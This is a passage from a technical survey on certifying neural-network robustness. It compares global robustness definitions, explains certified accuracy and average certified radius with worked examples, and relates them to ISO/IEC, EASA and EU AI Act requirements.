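Khedr and Shoukry also consider a special case of fairness that avoids the problem by comparing only people who are identical except in their sensitive attributes. The loan network satisfies this rule because changing an applicant's sex while keeping income fixed never changes the decision. The tolerance on the other features has to be exactly 0. If income could differ slightly too, a chain of applicants could alternate between the two sexes while income rises in small steps, and the rule would again require the same decision for every applicant.

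### Properties chosen for a particular attacker

All the distances so far measure how much the numbers in an input change. For a program that detects spam or malware, the effort a change takes matters more. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define five global properties with this in mind, including monotonicity, stability and high confidence. The paper's classifiers compute a score s(x) and classify an input as malicious if the score is at least 0.

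Monotonicity requires that raising one chosen feature j never lowers the score:

for all x and x′ that are equal except in feature j: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, then s(x) ≤ s(x′).

One of their classifiers looks for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background threads, so running more of them should never make a site look less suspicious. With suitably chosen features, monotonicity stops attackers from hiding malicious content by adding harmless content. The rule can also run the other way, so that having more followers should not make a Twitter account look more suspicious, since followers cost money.

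Stability limits how much influence a single feature can have:

for all x and x′ that are equal except in feature j: |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ c.

There is no ε here, because an attacker may be able to change feature j to any value. Chen and colleagues call a feature low-cost if changing it takes no significant time, effort or money.

The high-confidence property protects detections that the classifier is sure of:

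for all x and x′ that are equal except in low-cost features: if the probability of "malicious" at x is at least δ, then s(x′) ≥ 0.

With δ = 0.98, for example, an attacker who changes only low-cost features cannot get an almost certain detection reclassified as benign. The property covers only one direction, so a harmless input may still become a false alarm. Athavale and colleagues say this work inspired their asymmetric form.

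These properties avoid the impossibility proof in different ways. Monotonicity and stability allow the score to change and even to cross 0, while the high-confidence property exempts inputs near the boundary. Each property protects only against the changes it describes, so choosing the right ones requires knowing which features an attacker can alter cheaply. The loss of accuracy can be modest. Chen and colleagues trained a detector of spam accounts that satisfies all five properties. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than those of a standard model without guarantees. The detector is a set of logical rules rather than a neural network, so the result does not show that a large network could do the same.

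### Trivial guarantees

A classifier that computes the same scores for every input satisfies all of these definitions, but its poor accuracy makes the problem easy to notice. Abstention and confidence thresholds add less obvious ways to satisfy a definition.

A system that always answers ⊥ satisfies the abstention definition at every radius, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. Both confidence forms hold for any network whose confidence never exceeds the threshold, because the definition then applies to no pairs of inputs. Such a network can still be accurate. If we divide the example classifier's logits by 10 and restrict its inputs to the range from −5 to 5, it predicts the same classes, but its confidence never exceeds 0.62. At a threshold of 0.75, both forms then hold for every ε but guarantee robustness for no input.

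So neither a successful proof nor high accuracy shows that the guarantee covers any inputs. One also has to measure the share of realistic inputs that get a correct answer other than ⊥ or, for the confidence forms, a correct answer with confidence above the threshold. The minimum check is to find one input that exceeds the threshold. Athavale and colleagues ran a quick check like this on the networks in their 2026 paper and found such inputs for every benchmark except ACAS Xu. The check was not exhaustive, so it does not settle whether the ACAS Xu guarantees cover any inputs.

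### Poorly calibrated confidence

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. One objection to the confidence forms is that many networks are poorly calibrated. Athavale and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem but treat it as a separate line of research.

A proof of either form holds even if the network is poorly calibrated. Both forms use confidence only as a number the network computes, whether or not it matches the network's accuracy. But calibration affects which inputs the guarantee covers. An underconfident network satisfies the definitions easily, but the guarantee covers few inputs. An overconfident network tends to violate the definitions because it has high confidence close to its decision boundary. Multiplying the example's logits by 10 changes no predictions, but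 it raises the confidence to 0.88 at the inputs 0.2 and −0.2, which have different classes. Both forms then fail at ε = 1.5 with a threshold of 0.75.

A common way to recalibrate a network is to divide all its logits by a constant. This changes which inputs exceed a given threshold, so a proof from before the recalibration does not carry over at the same threshold.

A network can be well calibrated on its test set and still be very confident on both sides of a decision boundary that no test image comes near, because calibration is an average over a set of data, while a global definition covers every input in the domain. As with local robustness, a protected answer can still be wrong. Using a threshold to keep out wrong answers therefore requires evidence about accuracy at that confidence level, in addition to the robustness proof.

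### The definitions compared

The last column applies each definition to the one-dimensional example, with ε = 1.5 where the definition uses a radius.

| Definition | What it requires | What it gives up | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Close inputs get the same class | Every classifier with two or more classes on a connected domain | Fails, as it does for every ε above 0 |
| Abstention (Leino and colleagues) | Close inputs get the same class unless one gets ⊥ | Answers near the boundary; a small change can turn ⊥ into an answer | Holds if the system answers ⊥ wherever it is not locally robust at 0.75 |
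| Asymmetric confidence (Athavale and colleagues, 2024) | An input with confidence above τ shares its class with all close inputs | Any guarantee between inputs that both have low confidence | Fails at τ = 0.75; holds from about 0.82 |
| Symmetric confidence (Athavale and colleagues, 2026) | Close inputs get the same class if both have confidence above τ | Any guarantee for a pair in which either input has low confidence | Holds at τ = 0.75, and from about 0.68 |
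| Bounded output change, or (ε, δ) (Wurm) | The scores of close inputs differ by at most δ | Any direct guarantee about the class | Holds with δ = 1.5 |
| Within categories (Khedr and Shoukry; Biswas) | Close inputs with the same categorical values get the same class | Comparisons across categories; class changes due to continuous features alone | Fails, because without categories it is the plain definition |
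| Minimal bound for a class (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen) | An input whose margin for the class is at least δ keeps that class | Inputs with smaller margins; comparability between networks | The bound for class A is 1.5 |
| Security properties (Chen and colleagues) | Specified changes to chosen features have only limited effects on the score or class | Protection against any other change | With x as the score, monotonicity holds; stability and high confidence fail if an attacker can set x freely |

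## What does certified accuracy at a fixed radius measure?

Researchers usually summarize a certified classifier with one number, its certified accuracy at a radius r. This is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at radius r or more. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, call it certified robust accuracy, and Leino and colleagues call it verified-robust accuracy.

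Let S be a set of test inputs x with correct labels y, and let R(x) be the certified radius at x, the largest radius for which the certifier has a proof. Under the definition in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), certified accuracy is

CA(r) = (number of inputs x in S with F(x) = y and R(x) ≥ r) / (number of inputs in S).

CA(r) is also the ordinary accuracy of a system that answers where R(x) ≥ r and outputs ⊥ everywhere else, because an abstention counts as a wrong answer. Some papers, such as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), use R(x) > r instead, which changes the result only for inputs whose radius is exactly r.

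### Ten test inputs

Suppose a classifier sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs. A certifier computes a radius for each photograph, and an attack searches for the nearest adversarial example for each one the classifier labels correctly.

| Photograph | Correct label | Prediction | Certified radius | Nearest adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | cat | cat | 0.7 | 0.8 |
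| 3 | cat | dog | 0.8 | – |
| 4 | dog | dog | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | dog | dog | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | cat | cat | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | dog | dog | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 8 | dog | cat | 0.2 | – |
| 9 | cat | cat | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | dog | dog | 0 | 0.6 |

The classifier is right about eight of the ten photographs, so its clean accuracy, which ignores robustness, is 80%. At r = 0.5, photographs 1 to 5 have a large enough certified radius. But the classifier is wrong about photograph 3, so only four count and its certified accuracy is 40%.

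Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the attack finds no adversarial example within r. The same ten photographs give these scores:

| Radius | Share certified, right or wrong | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Photograph 3 is misclassified, so its certified radius of 0.8 proves only that small changes won't correct the mistake. The share of inputs certified regardless of correctness includes such cases, so it can make a classifier look better than it is. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports the share of inputs with any positive radius in a separate column from certified accuracy. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) sets the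 radius of a misclassified input to 0, so certified accuracy equals the share certified regardless of correctness at every r above 0.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) points out that one round of certification gives the certified accuracy at every radius r, because each photograph has its own radius. Many verifiers instead return yes or no for one radius chosen beforehand, so computing the certified accuracy at another radius takes another round.

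### A lower bound and an upper bound

The true robust accuracy at r is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct class throughout the ball of radius r. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest wrong answer, while an adversarial example gives an upper bound. For photograph 6, this distance is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so we cannot tell whether the classifier is robust there at 0.5. The same is true of photograph 10. The classifier's true robust accuracy at 0.5 is therefore at least 40% and at most 60%. In general,

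certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

The first inequality holds only if the certifier is sound. Randomized smoothing certifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. At the common error rate of 0.001 per input, up to 10 of 10,000 inputs could be wrongly certified on average, which would inflate the score by 0.1 percentage points.

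The gap between the bounds varies widely from network to network. In 2021, Leino and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). An ordinary network had 85.7% clean accuracy, 31.9% accuracy under attack and 0% certified accuracy. Their own network had 77.0%, 69.2% and 58.4%, respectively.

Certified accuracy measures how easy a network is to certify as well as how robust it is, so a network with a certified accuracy near 0 may still be quite robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. One was trained on adversarial examples, and the other was also trained to be easy to verify. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, the first kept 72.41% accuracy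 and the second 68.39%, but their certified accuracies were approximately 0 and 65.08%. The first network may well be the more robust of the two, but the verifier could not prove its robustness.

Comparing the bounds also shows whether better proofs could raise a low score. At 8/255, the easily verified network from Melis and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy under attack of 36.69%. A perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points, because the network misclassifies the remaining 63% of images or has a known adversarial example for them.

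### From test inputs to other inputs

Suppose the test inputs of the one-dimensional example classifier are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 and the sign of x always gives the correct label, so clean accuracy is 100%. The certified radius at x is |x|, the distance from x to the boundary at 0. This radius is at least 1.5 for inputs from −10 to −1.5 and from 1.5 to 10, which cover 17 of the range's 20 units. The certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is therefore 17/20, or 85%.

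Yet this classifier fails the plain global definition at every ε. If no test inputs fell between −1.5 and 1.5, its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 would rise to 100%, but the classifier would still fail. Certified accuracy counts local proofs at the test inputs, and a pair of inputs near the boundary can violate the global property without affecting any of those proofs.

The 85% also depends on the certifier. With the looser bound that divides every radius by √2, a certified radius of 1.5 requires |x| to be at least 2.12, so the same classifier scores 79%.

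Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write that a network's designer would ideally know its local robustness at every input. Verifiers for this global property cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can, so designers commonly "estimate" global robustness from local robustness on a test set. The estimate guarantees nothing about the balls around unseen inputs, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen consider it useful for comparing networks.

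Measurements on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, show that the proofs cover very little of the input space. The two closest test images are 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so balls of radius 0.1 around the test images never touch. Each ball fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space of possible images, so all 10,000 together fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of it. Nearly all of that space is meaningless noise, so the fraction is a poor guide to how many realistic digits the balls cover. But a new digit will usually lie outside every certified ball, so any conclusion about it has to be statistical.

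If the test inputs are independent draws from the same source as future inputs, a certified accuracy of p on n test inputs has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 inputs, the margin is 0.0096, or about one percentage point either way. It does not account for a change in the kind of inputs the system receives.

Certifying fewer images takes less computation but widens the margin of error. According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard smoothing procedure uses up to 100,000 samples for each image from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. With only 500 images, a certified accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points.

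Many published improvements are smaller than this. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' method beat the best earlier one by 0.48 points. Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than their separate margins suggest, but retraining a network also changes its score. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues trained three networks with each of three methods, and the reported spread ranged from 0.15 to 0.90 points, so a half-point lead from a single training run is weak evidence that one method is better.

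### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In Melis and colleagues' comparison of ℓ∞ certificates on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT and SortNet have the highest scores. AD-CERT, their own method, trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained one while keeping the verifier's bounds tight. SortNet, an older network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz bound of 1, scores higher than AD-CERT at radius 8/255.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares several training methods for ℓ2 certificates from randomized smoothing. The smoothing rows below give the best score in that comparison at each radius, with the same network's accuracy at radius 0 as its clean accuracy.

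| Data set | Norm and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 76.6% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 59.3% | 38.9% |
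| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 64.2% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 55.0% | 44.0% |

The comparison leaves out several newer methods that Sun and colleagues include in their own survey of the field, so the smoothing scores are not the highest reported.

Lipschitz bounds give ℓ2 certificates without a statistical error rate, but they have been hard to use on large networks. Most earlier systems had no more than 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and reported certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. The gains did not level off as the networks grew. Hu and colleagues also claim the best results on CIFAR-10.

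Certificates of this kind cover only narrow tasks for large language models so far. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* certifies an intrusion detector based on a language model, but only against changes to certain numerical features of network traffic. Open-ended text has no obvious equivalent of a radius in pixel space.

### What a single radius hides

A network that always answers "ship" has a valid certificate at every radius, so its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is always 10%, the share of test images that show ships. Some real networks score lower at large radii, such as a smoothed network in Sun and colleagues' comparison that had 68.7% accuracy at radius 0 but 9.4% at radius 1.5. If 90% of a test set belongs to one class, as may happen in intrusion detection, a network that always answers with that class scores 90% at every radius. A score at a large radius is therefore hard to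 interpret without knowing the share of the most common class.

Certified accuracy can be 0 at a given radius because the certificate cannot reach that radius. In randomized smoothing, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, p stays slightly below 1 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so every method in Sun and colleagues' comparison scores 0% at radius 1. With σ = 1, the same methods score between 23.8% and 31.1% at that radius, though their accuracy at radius 0 is much lower than with σ = 0.25.

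The norm matters as much as the radius, because changing each of d features by ε gives a change with an ℓ2 length of ε√d. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* uses this conversion to show that its ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15 do not fully cover an attacker who can change each feature by 0.05, since those changes can have an ℓ2 length of about 0.19 to 0.26.

The conversion also allows a rough comparison between rows of the table above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43. If both papers scale pixels from 0 to 1, the smoothed network with 59.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also has at least 59.3% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. AD-CERT's 65.08% is modestly higher. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best smoothing score at 1.75 is 23.1%, well below the scores of AD-CERT and SortNet. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate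 of 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, so it helps little against an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot.

Rankings can also reverse as the radius grows. AD-CERT beats SortNet by 8 points at 2/255 and loses to it by 4.5 points at 8/255, although both methods use a separate network for each radius. The same thing happens with smoothed networks certified once and scored at every radius. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared plain training on noisy images with CAT-RS, a more elaborate training method published in 2023:

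| ℓ2 radius | Plain noise training | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.5% |

Plain training scores higher than CAT-RS at radius 0.25 but lower at 0.5, so if a paper reported only one of these scores, its ranking of the two methods would depend on which radius it chose.

When a verifier searches case by case, certified accuracy also depends on the time limit. Melis and colleagues first run AutoAttack on each correctly classified image. If it finds no adversarial example, they try increasingly powerful verifiers, with a limit of 400 seconds for the last stage and 1,000 seconds overall. An image that times out counts as uncertified, so a faster computer could raise the score without any change to the network. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 took about three days.

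The adversarially trained network's score of approximately 0 comes from such a limit. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten test images, and it proved none of them robust within 1,000 seconds. Even if these images were a random sample, ten failures would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%. The result shows that the network is hard to verify, but not that its score is near 0.

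### Average certified radius

Researchers can avoid choosing a radius by averaging the certified radii over the whole test set, counting each wrong prediction as 0. This average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r. It is 0.34 for the ten photographs and 5 for the one-dimensional example with inputs from −10 to 10. The average certified radius became a standard measure for randomized smoothing, but Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it.

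Sun and colleagues first prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Its answers agree on all noisy copies of an input, so only the number of samples limits its certified radius. They then compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, so it is wrong half the time. The other is right on every input, with its answers agreeing on 90% of the noisy copies.

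| Noisy samples per input | Constant classifier | Accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of samples grows, and above 200 samples the constant classifier always ranks first. Two papers that use different numbers of samples could therefore rank the classifiers differently.

The average also increases far more with progress on easy inputs than on hard ones. Raising the agreement among noisy copies of an easy input from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising the agreement from 0 to 76% on a hard input increases the average by the same amount, although it turns a wrong answer into a correct, certified one. So a face recognition system could have a high average even if it never learned some people's faces.

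Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias has affected training methods by measuring how strongly each image influenced the network's weights during training. In plain noise training, easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones, but in CAT-RS they had 4.28 times as much. The researchers also built a method that deliberately exploits the bias by discarding hard images partway through training, repeating the easiest ones more often and searching for noise that still causes the network to misclassify them. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this raised the average certified radius from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above CAT-RS, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. On ImageNet, it reproduced between 85% and 97% of the gains of the best existing methods over plain noise training.

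The average certified radius has influenced which methods researchers present as the best. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that proposed new training methods or network designs and claimed the best results, seven based the claim solely on that average and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

There seems to be no published reply to the critique, but the critique itself contains part of a defence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress, because the newer methods raise certified accuracy at large radii. At radius 1, CAT-RS has a certified accuracy of 38.5%, compared with 23.7% for plain noise training, so it is the better choice for someone who needs protection at that radius. The constant classifier is a problem for certified accuracy at a fixed radius as well as for the average, since on two equally common classes its certified accuracy is 50% at every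 radius.

Sun and colleagues recommend instead reporting the best certified accuracy at each of several radii, choosing the noise level separately for each radius. They suggest publishing the distribution of agreement rates among noisy copies when the number of samples varies between studies. One classifier is at least as good as another, whatever the number of samples, if it has at least as large a share of inputs above each agreement rate from 50% to 100%.

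## When does a claim about a deployed system need more than certified accuracy?

Certified accuracy counts the test inputs that have a proof of local robustness. Claims about a deployed system concern other inputs, and the evidence they need depends on which ones.

| Claim | Inputs it covers | Does certified accuracy support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 60% of answers will be correct, even if someone changes each input by up to ε" | An average over future inputs | Yes, if they come from the same source as the test set and no change within ε alters the true class |
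| "This answer would be the same for any input within ε" | The input that has just arrived | No, it takes a certificate for that input |
| "Similar situations never get conflicting answers" | Every pair of close inputs in the operating domain | No, it takes a global property |

### Averages over future inputs

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that papers on certification often don't state what it guarantees about a model as a whole. (The ℓp norms include ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) The paper proves a guarantee about average accuracy. Suppose that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, that an attacker can change each one by at most ε, and that no such change alters the true class. The model's accuracy on the altered inputs is then at least its certified accuracy on the originals, whichever of these changes the attacker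 makes.

1. Since the true class doesn't change within ε, an altered input x + δ has the same correct answer as x.
2. If the model is correct and certified at x, it gives that answer at x + δ too, for every δ the attacker can choose.
3. So the share of altered inputs that get a correct answer is at least the share of originals that are correct and certified.

Certified accuracy here means the exact share of inputs over the whole distribution, so a measured score still has a margin of error. Accuracy under attack doesn't give the guarantee that certification does, because a new attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

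For an app that sorts holiday photographs, where no single mistake costs much, an average like this may be all the operator needs.

### When different inputs arrive

The one-dimensional example classifier has a certified accuracy of 85% at radius 1.5 when its inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10. If all its inputs instead lie strictly between −1.5 and 1.5, its certified accuracy falls to 0, because each input is less than 1.5 from the boundary. The network and its certificates have not changed, and the network still classifies every unaltered input correctly. If a fraction q of the inputs fall in that band, certified accuracy is 1 − q.

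A guarantee that holds under every possible shift in the input distribution must hold even if the same input arrives every time. It must therefore hold at each input separately, so it is a claim about the whole domain rather than an average.

Some shifts are unintended. In a draft standard on statistical tests of robustness, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) give the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used where 80% of speakers are male. If its certified accuracy were 70% for men and 50% for women, the overall figure would rise from 60% to 66%. If 80% of speakers were female instead, it would fall to 54%.

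Natural shifts are often milder than the constructed one above. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind not used in training. Both certified robustness and robustness against attacks carried over to the new images. But how well robustness carried over correlated only weakly with how similar the images looked, so visual resemblance to the test set is weak evidence that the old score still holds.

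A guarantee can also cover distribution shifts of a limited size. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds a model's accuracy on any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the original, roughly the average distance inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the one-dimensional example, pushing all the inputs into the band means moving them about 3.6 on average. The method needs a measure of distance chosen in advance, and the paper leaves changes in weather, user preferences and facial expressions to future work.

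Once a shift has happened, restoring the guarantee can require a system to leave many requests unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only some of their inputs. When 30% of the requests to one system fell outside its scope, the precision of a policy set before the shift dropped to 0.753. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting cannot help if the inputs look the same as before and only the correct responses change. Monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time. These results concern correctness rather than robustness, but the same shifts can affect certified accuracy because it counts only correct answers.

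An attacker who chooses the starting input poses a different problem. Mangal and colleagues' theorem assumes that the attacker can only alter an input drawn from the distribution, such as a stranger's photograph. Someone who writes malware can prepare ten programs and submit the most promising one. In the example, 15% of ordinary inputs can cross the boundary with a change of 1.5, so the probability that ten random candidates include at least one such input is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can start at 0.1 and succeed every time. Fresh test data can reveal a natural shift that lasts for months, but it does little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

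### One answer in use

If a model's certified accuracy is 60%, a user who receives an answer can't tell whether it belongs to the certified 60% without running the certifier on that input.

Mangal and colleagues prove that if a model has a certificate of radius ε at the input it receives, and an attacker changed the original by at most ε, then the model gives the same answer it would have given for the original. They conclude that the input is "not an adversarial example".

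Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They argue that a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with an input, because adversarial examples can have certificates too.

The two results are compatible, as the one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the defender plans for changes of up to 1.5, and an attacker turns −0.4, which gets class B, into 2.1, which gets class A. The certificate at 2.1 has a radius of 2.1, so it passes the defender's check. It correctly guarantees the same class within 1.5 of 2.1, but the defender cannot tell from it that the attacker moved the input by 2.5. Cullen and colleagues accept that the class stays constant if the attacker is known to respect the bound, but object that real attackers need not respect it.

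An attacker can also exploit the difference between norms. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph by one brightness level out of 255 is barely visible, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.52, which exceeds a certified radius of 1. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers with access to certificates can use them to rule out places to look for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

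Their larger worry is that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A company that hears the word "guarantee" may decide that it needs no other protection. They answer the objection that partial protection is still an improvement by arguing that false confidence could draw attention away from other security measures. They support this by pointing to differential privacy (a way of publishing statistics with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about any individual), where privacy guarantees risk becoming advertising material. The comparison makes the worry plausible but does not measure how people react to robustness certificates.

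Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the impact of this research was unclear and that certified defences were not widely adopted. They consider resistance to small changes in an ℓp norm a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and they see certification as the way to end the contest between defences and ever stronger attacks. They also doubt that anyone can formally specify when two images mean the same thing. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

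So the two papers differ less on the mathematics than on how people will interpret a certificate. Cullen and colleagues' criticism applies to a vendor who advertises a model only as "certified robust". It is much weaker against a claim that states the norm, the radius and the assumption that attackers stay within that radius. There seems to be no published reply to their paper.

### Every input in the operating domain

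Some claims allow no exceptions. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Similar readings should not lead to drastically different actions, and control systems often need this consistency across a wide region of the input space.

Local proofs leave gaps in that region. Suppose the distance to the car ahead ranges from 0 to 100 metres, and engineers certify the controller at 100 test distances with a radius of 0.2 metres. The certificates cover at most 40 of the 100 metres. A car that closes in from 80 metres to 20 passes through every distance in between, including the uncertified ones. If distance were the only input, 250 evenly spaced proofs would cover the range. With five inputs that each need 250 steps, it would take 250⁵ proofs, or nearly a trillion.

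One objection to global properties is that nearly all possible inputs to an image classifier are meaningless noise, so it doesn't matter how the network classifies them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) shows that including these inputs can also weaken a proof. One method the paper tests uses a Lipschitz bound for the whole input space. A network's output may change slowly near real data and quickly elsewhere, and the bound has to allow for the fastest change anywhere. On networks not trained to keep this bound small, the method could not rule out an error rate above 90%.

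Better training has since removed much of this looseness. According to Mangal and colleagues, by 2023 networks trained with a global Lipschitz bound had the highest certified accuracy among methods whose certificates have no statistical error. They also cite Leino's theorem that, if the classes are far enough apart, some function classifies the data perfectly and has a global Lipschitz bound that gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. Training may not find such a function, and a network may need extra capacity to approximate it. Boetius and Leue note that the definition of global robustness with abstention also lets a network be unstable on noise, as long as it outputs ⊥ there.

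Another way to meet the objection is to restrict the property to the inputs that the system is supposed to handle. Fukuda and colleagues define global robustness over a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a cruise controller, the box might contain distances from 0 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second, and a simple check could reject any reading outside it. (A box is still a connected domain, so the plain definition remains unusable.)

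A box is much less useful for images, because noise also satisfies the limits on each pixel. In their standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023) define a domain by attributes of the environment. For a face recognition system, the domain might include only images in which the face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and is more than 70% visible. A person can apply this description, but a verifier needs conditions on pixel values, and nobody knows exactly how to express "more than 70% visible" in those terms.

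The domain should be chosen by people who know how the system will operate, rather than by those who run the verifier. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to characterise such domains. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that developers in European aviation are to define a concept of operations, an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for its machine learning component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) works through these steps for a collision-avoidance system and derives the component's domain from the other two descriptions. If the domain is too narrow, the aircraft may leave it and the proof no longer applies, but if it is too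 wide, the proof may fail because of situations that never occur.

### What standards and laws ask for

The official texts seem to let developers choose fairly freely among local, global and statistical evidence. In the introduction to their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC write that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires some formal analysis. Their worked example concerns local robustness, namely whether modifying a pixel of a given image changes the network's label for that image. The standard also has clauses on covering parts of the input domain and on robustness over a domain of operation.

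In the 2025 draft standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC associate formal methods with "locally varying conditions" and recommend statistical methods for exploring the input space more widely. Developers would have to specify the perturbations the system should withstand, justify their thresholds, and regularly collect new data during operation to check that the thresholds still hold. Certified accuracy would fit this scheme well, and measuring it repeatedly would help detect natural shifts, but sampling the input space more widely still supports only claims about averages.

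EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, plans to turn its guidance on machine learning into rules and acceptable means of compliance. The emphasis on a defined operating domain suits claims about every input in that domain, but slides from EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) list empirical and statistical methods, as well as formal ones, as available approaches to robustness.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures should address where appropriate. It does not distinguish local from global robustness, so a developer could cite certified accuracy as evidence of compliance, but it sets no norm, radius or minimum share of inputs that must be robust.

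### When a small change alters the true class

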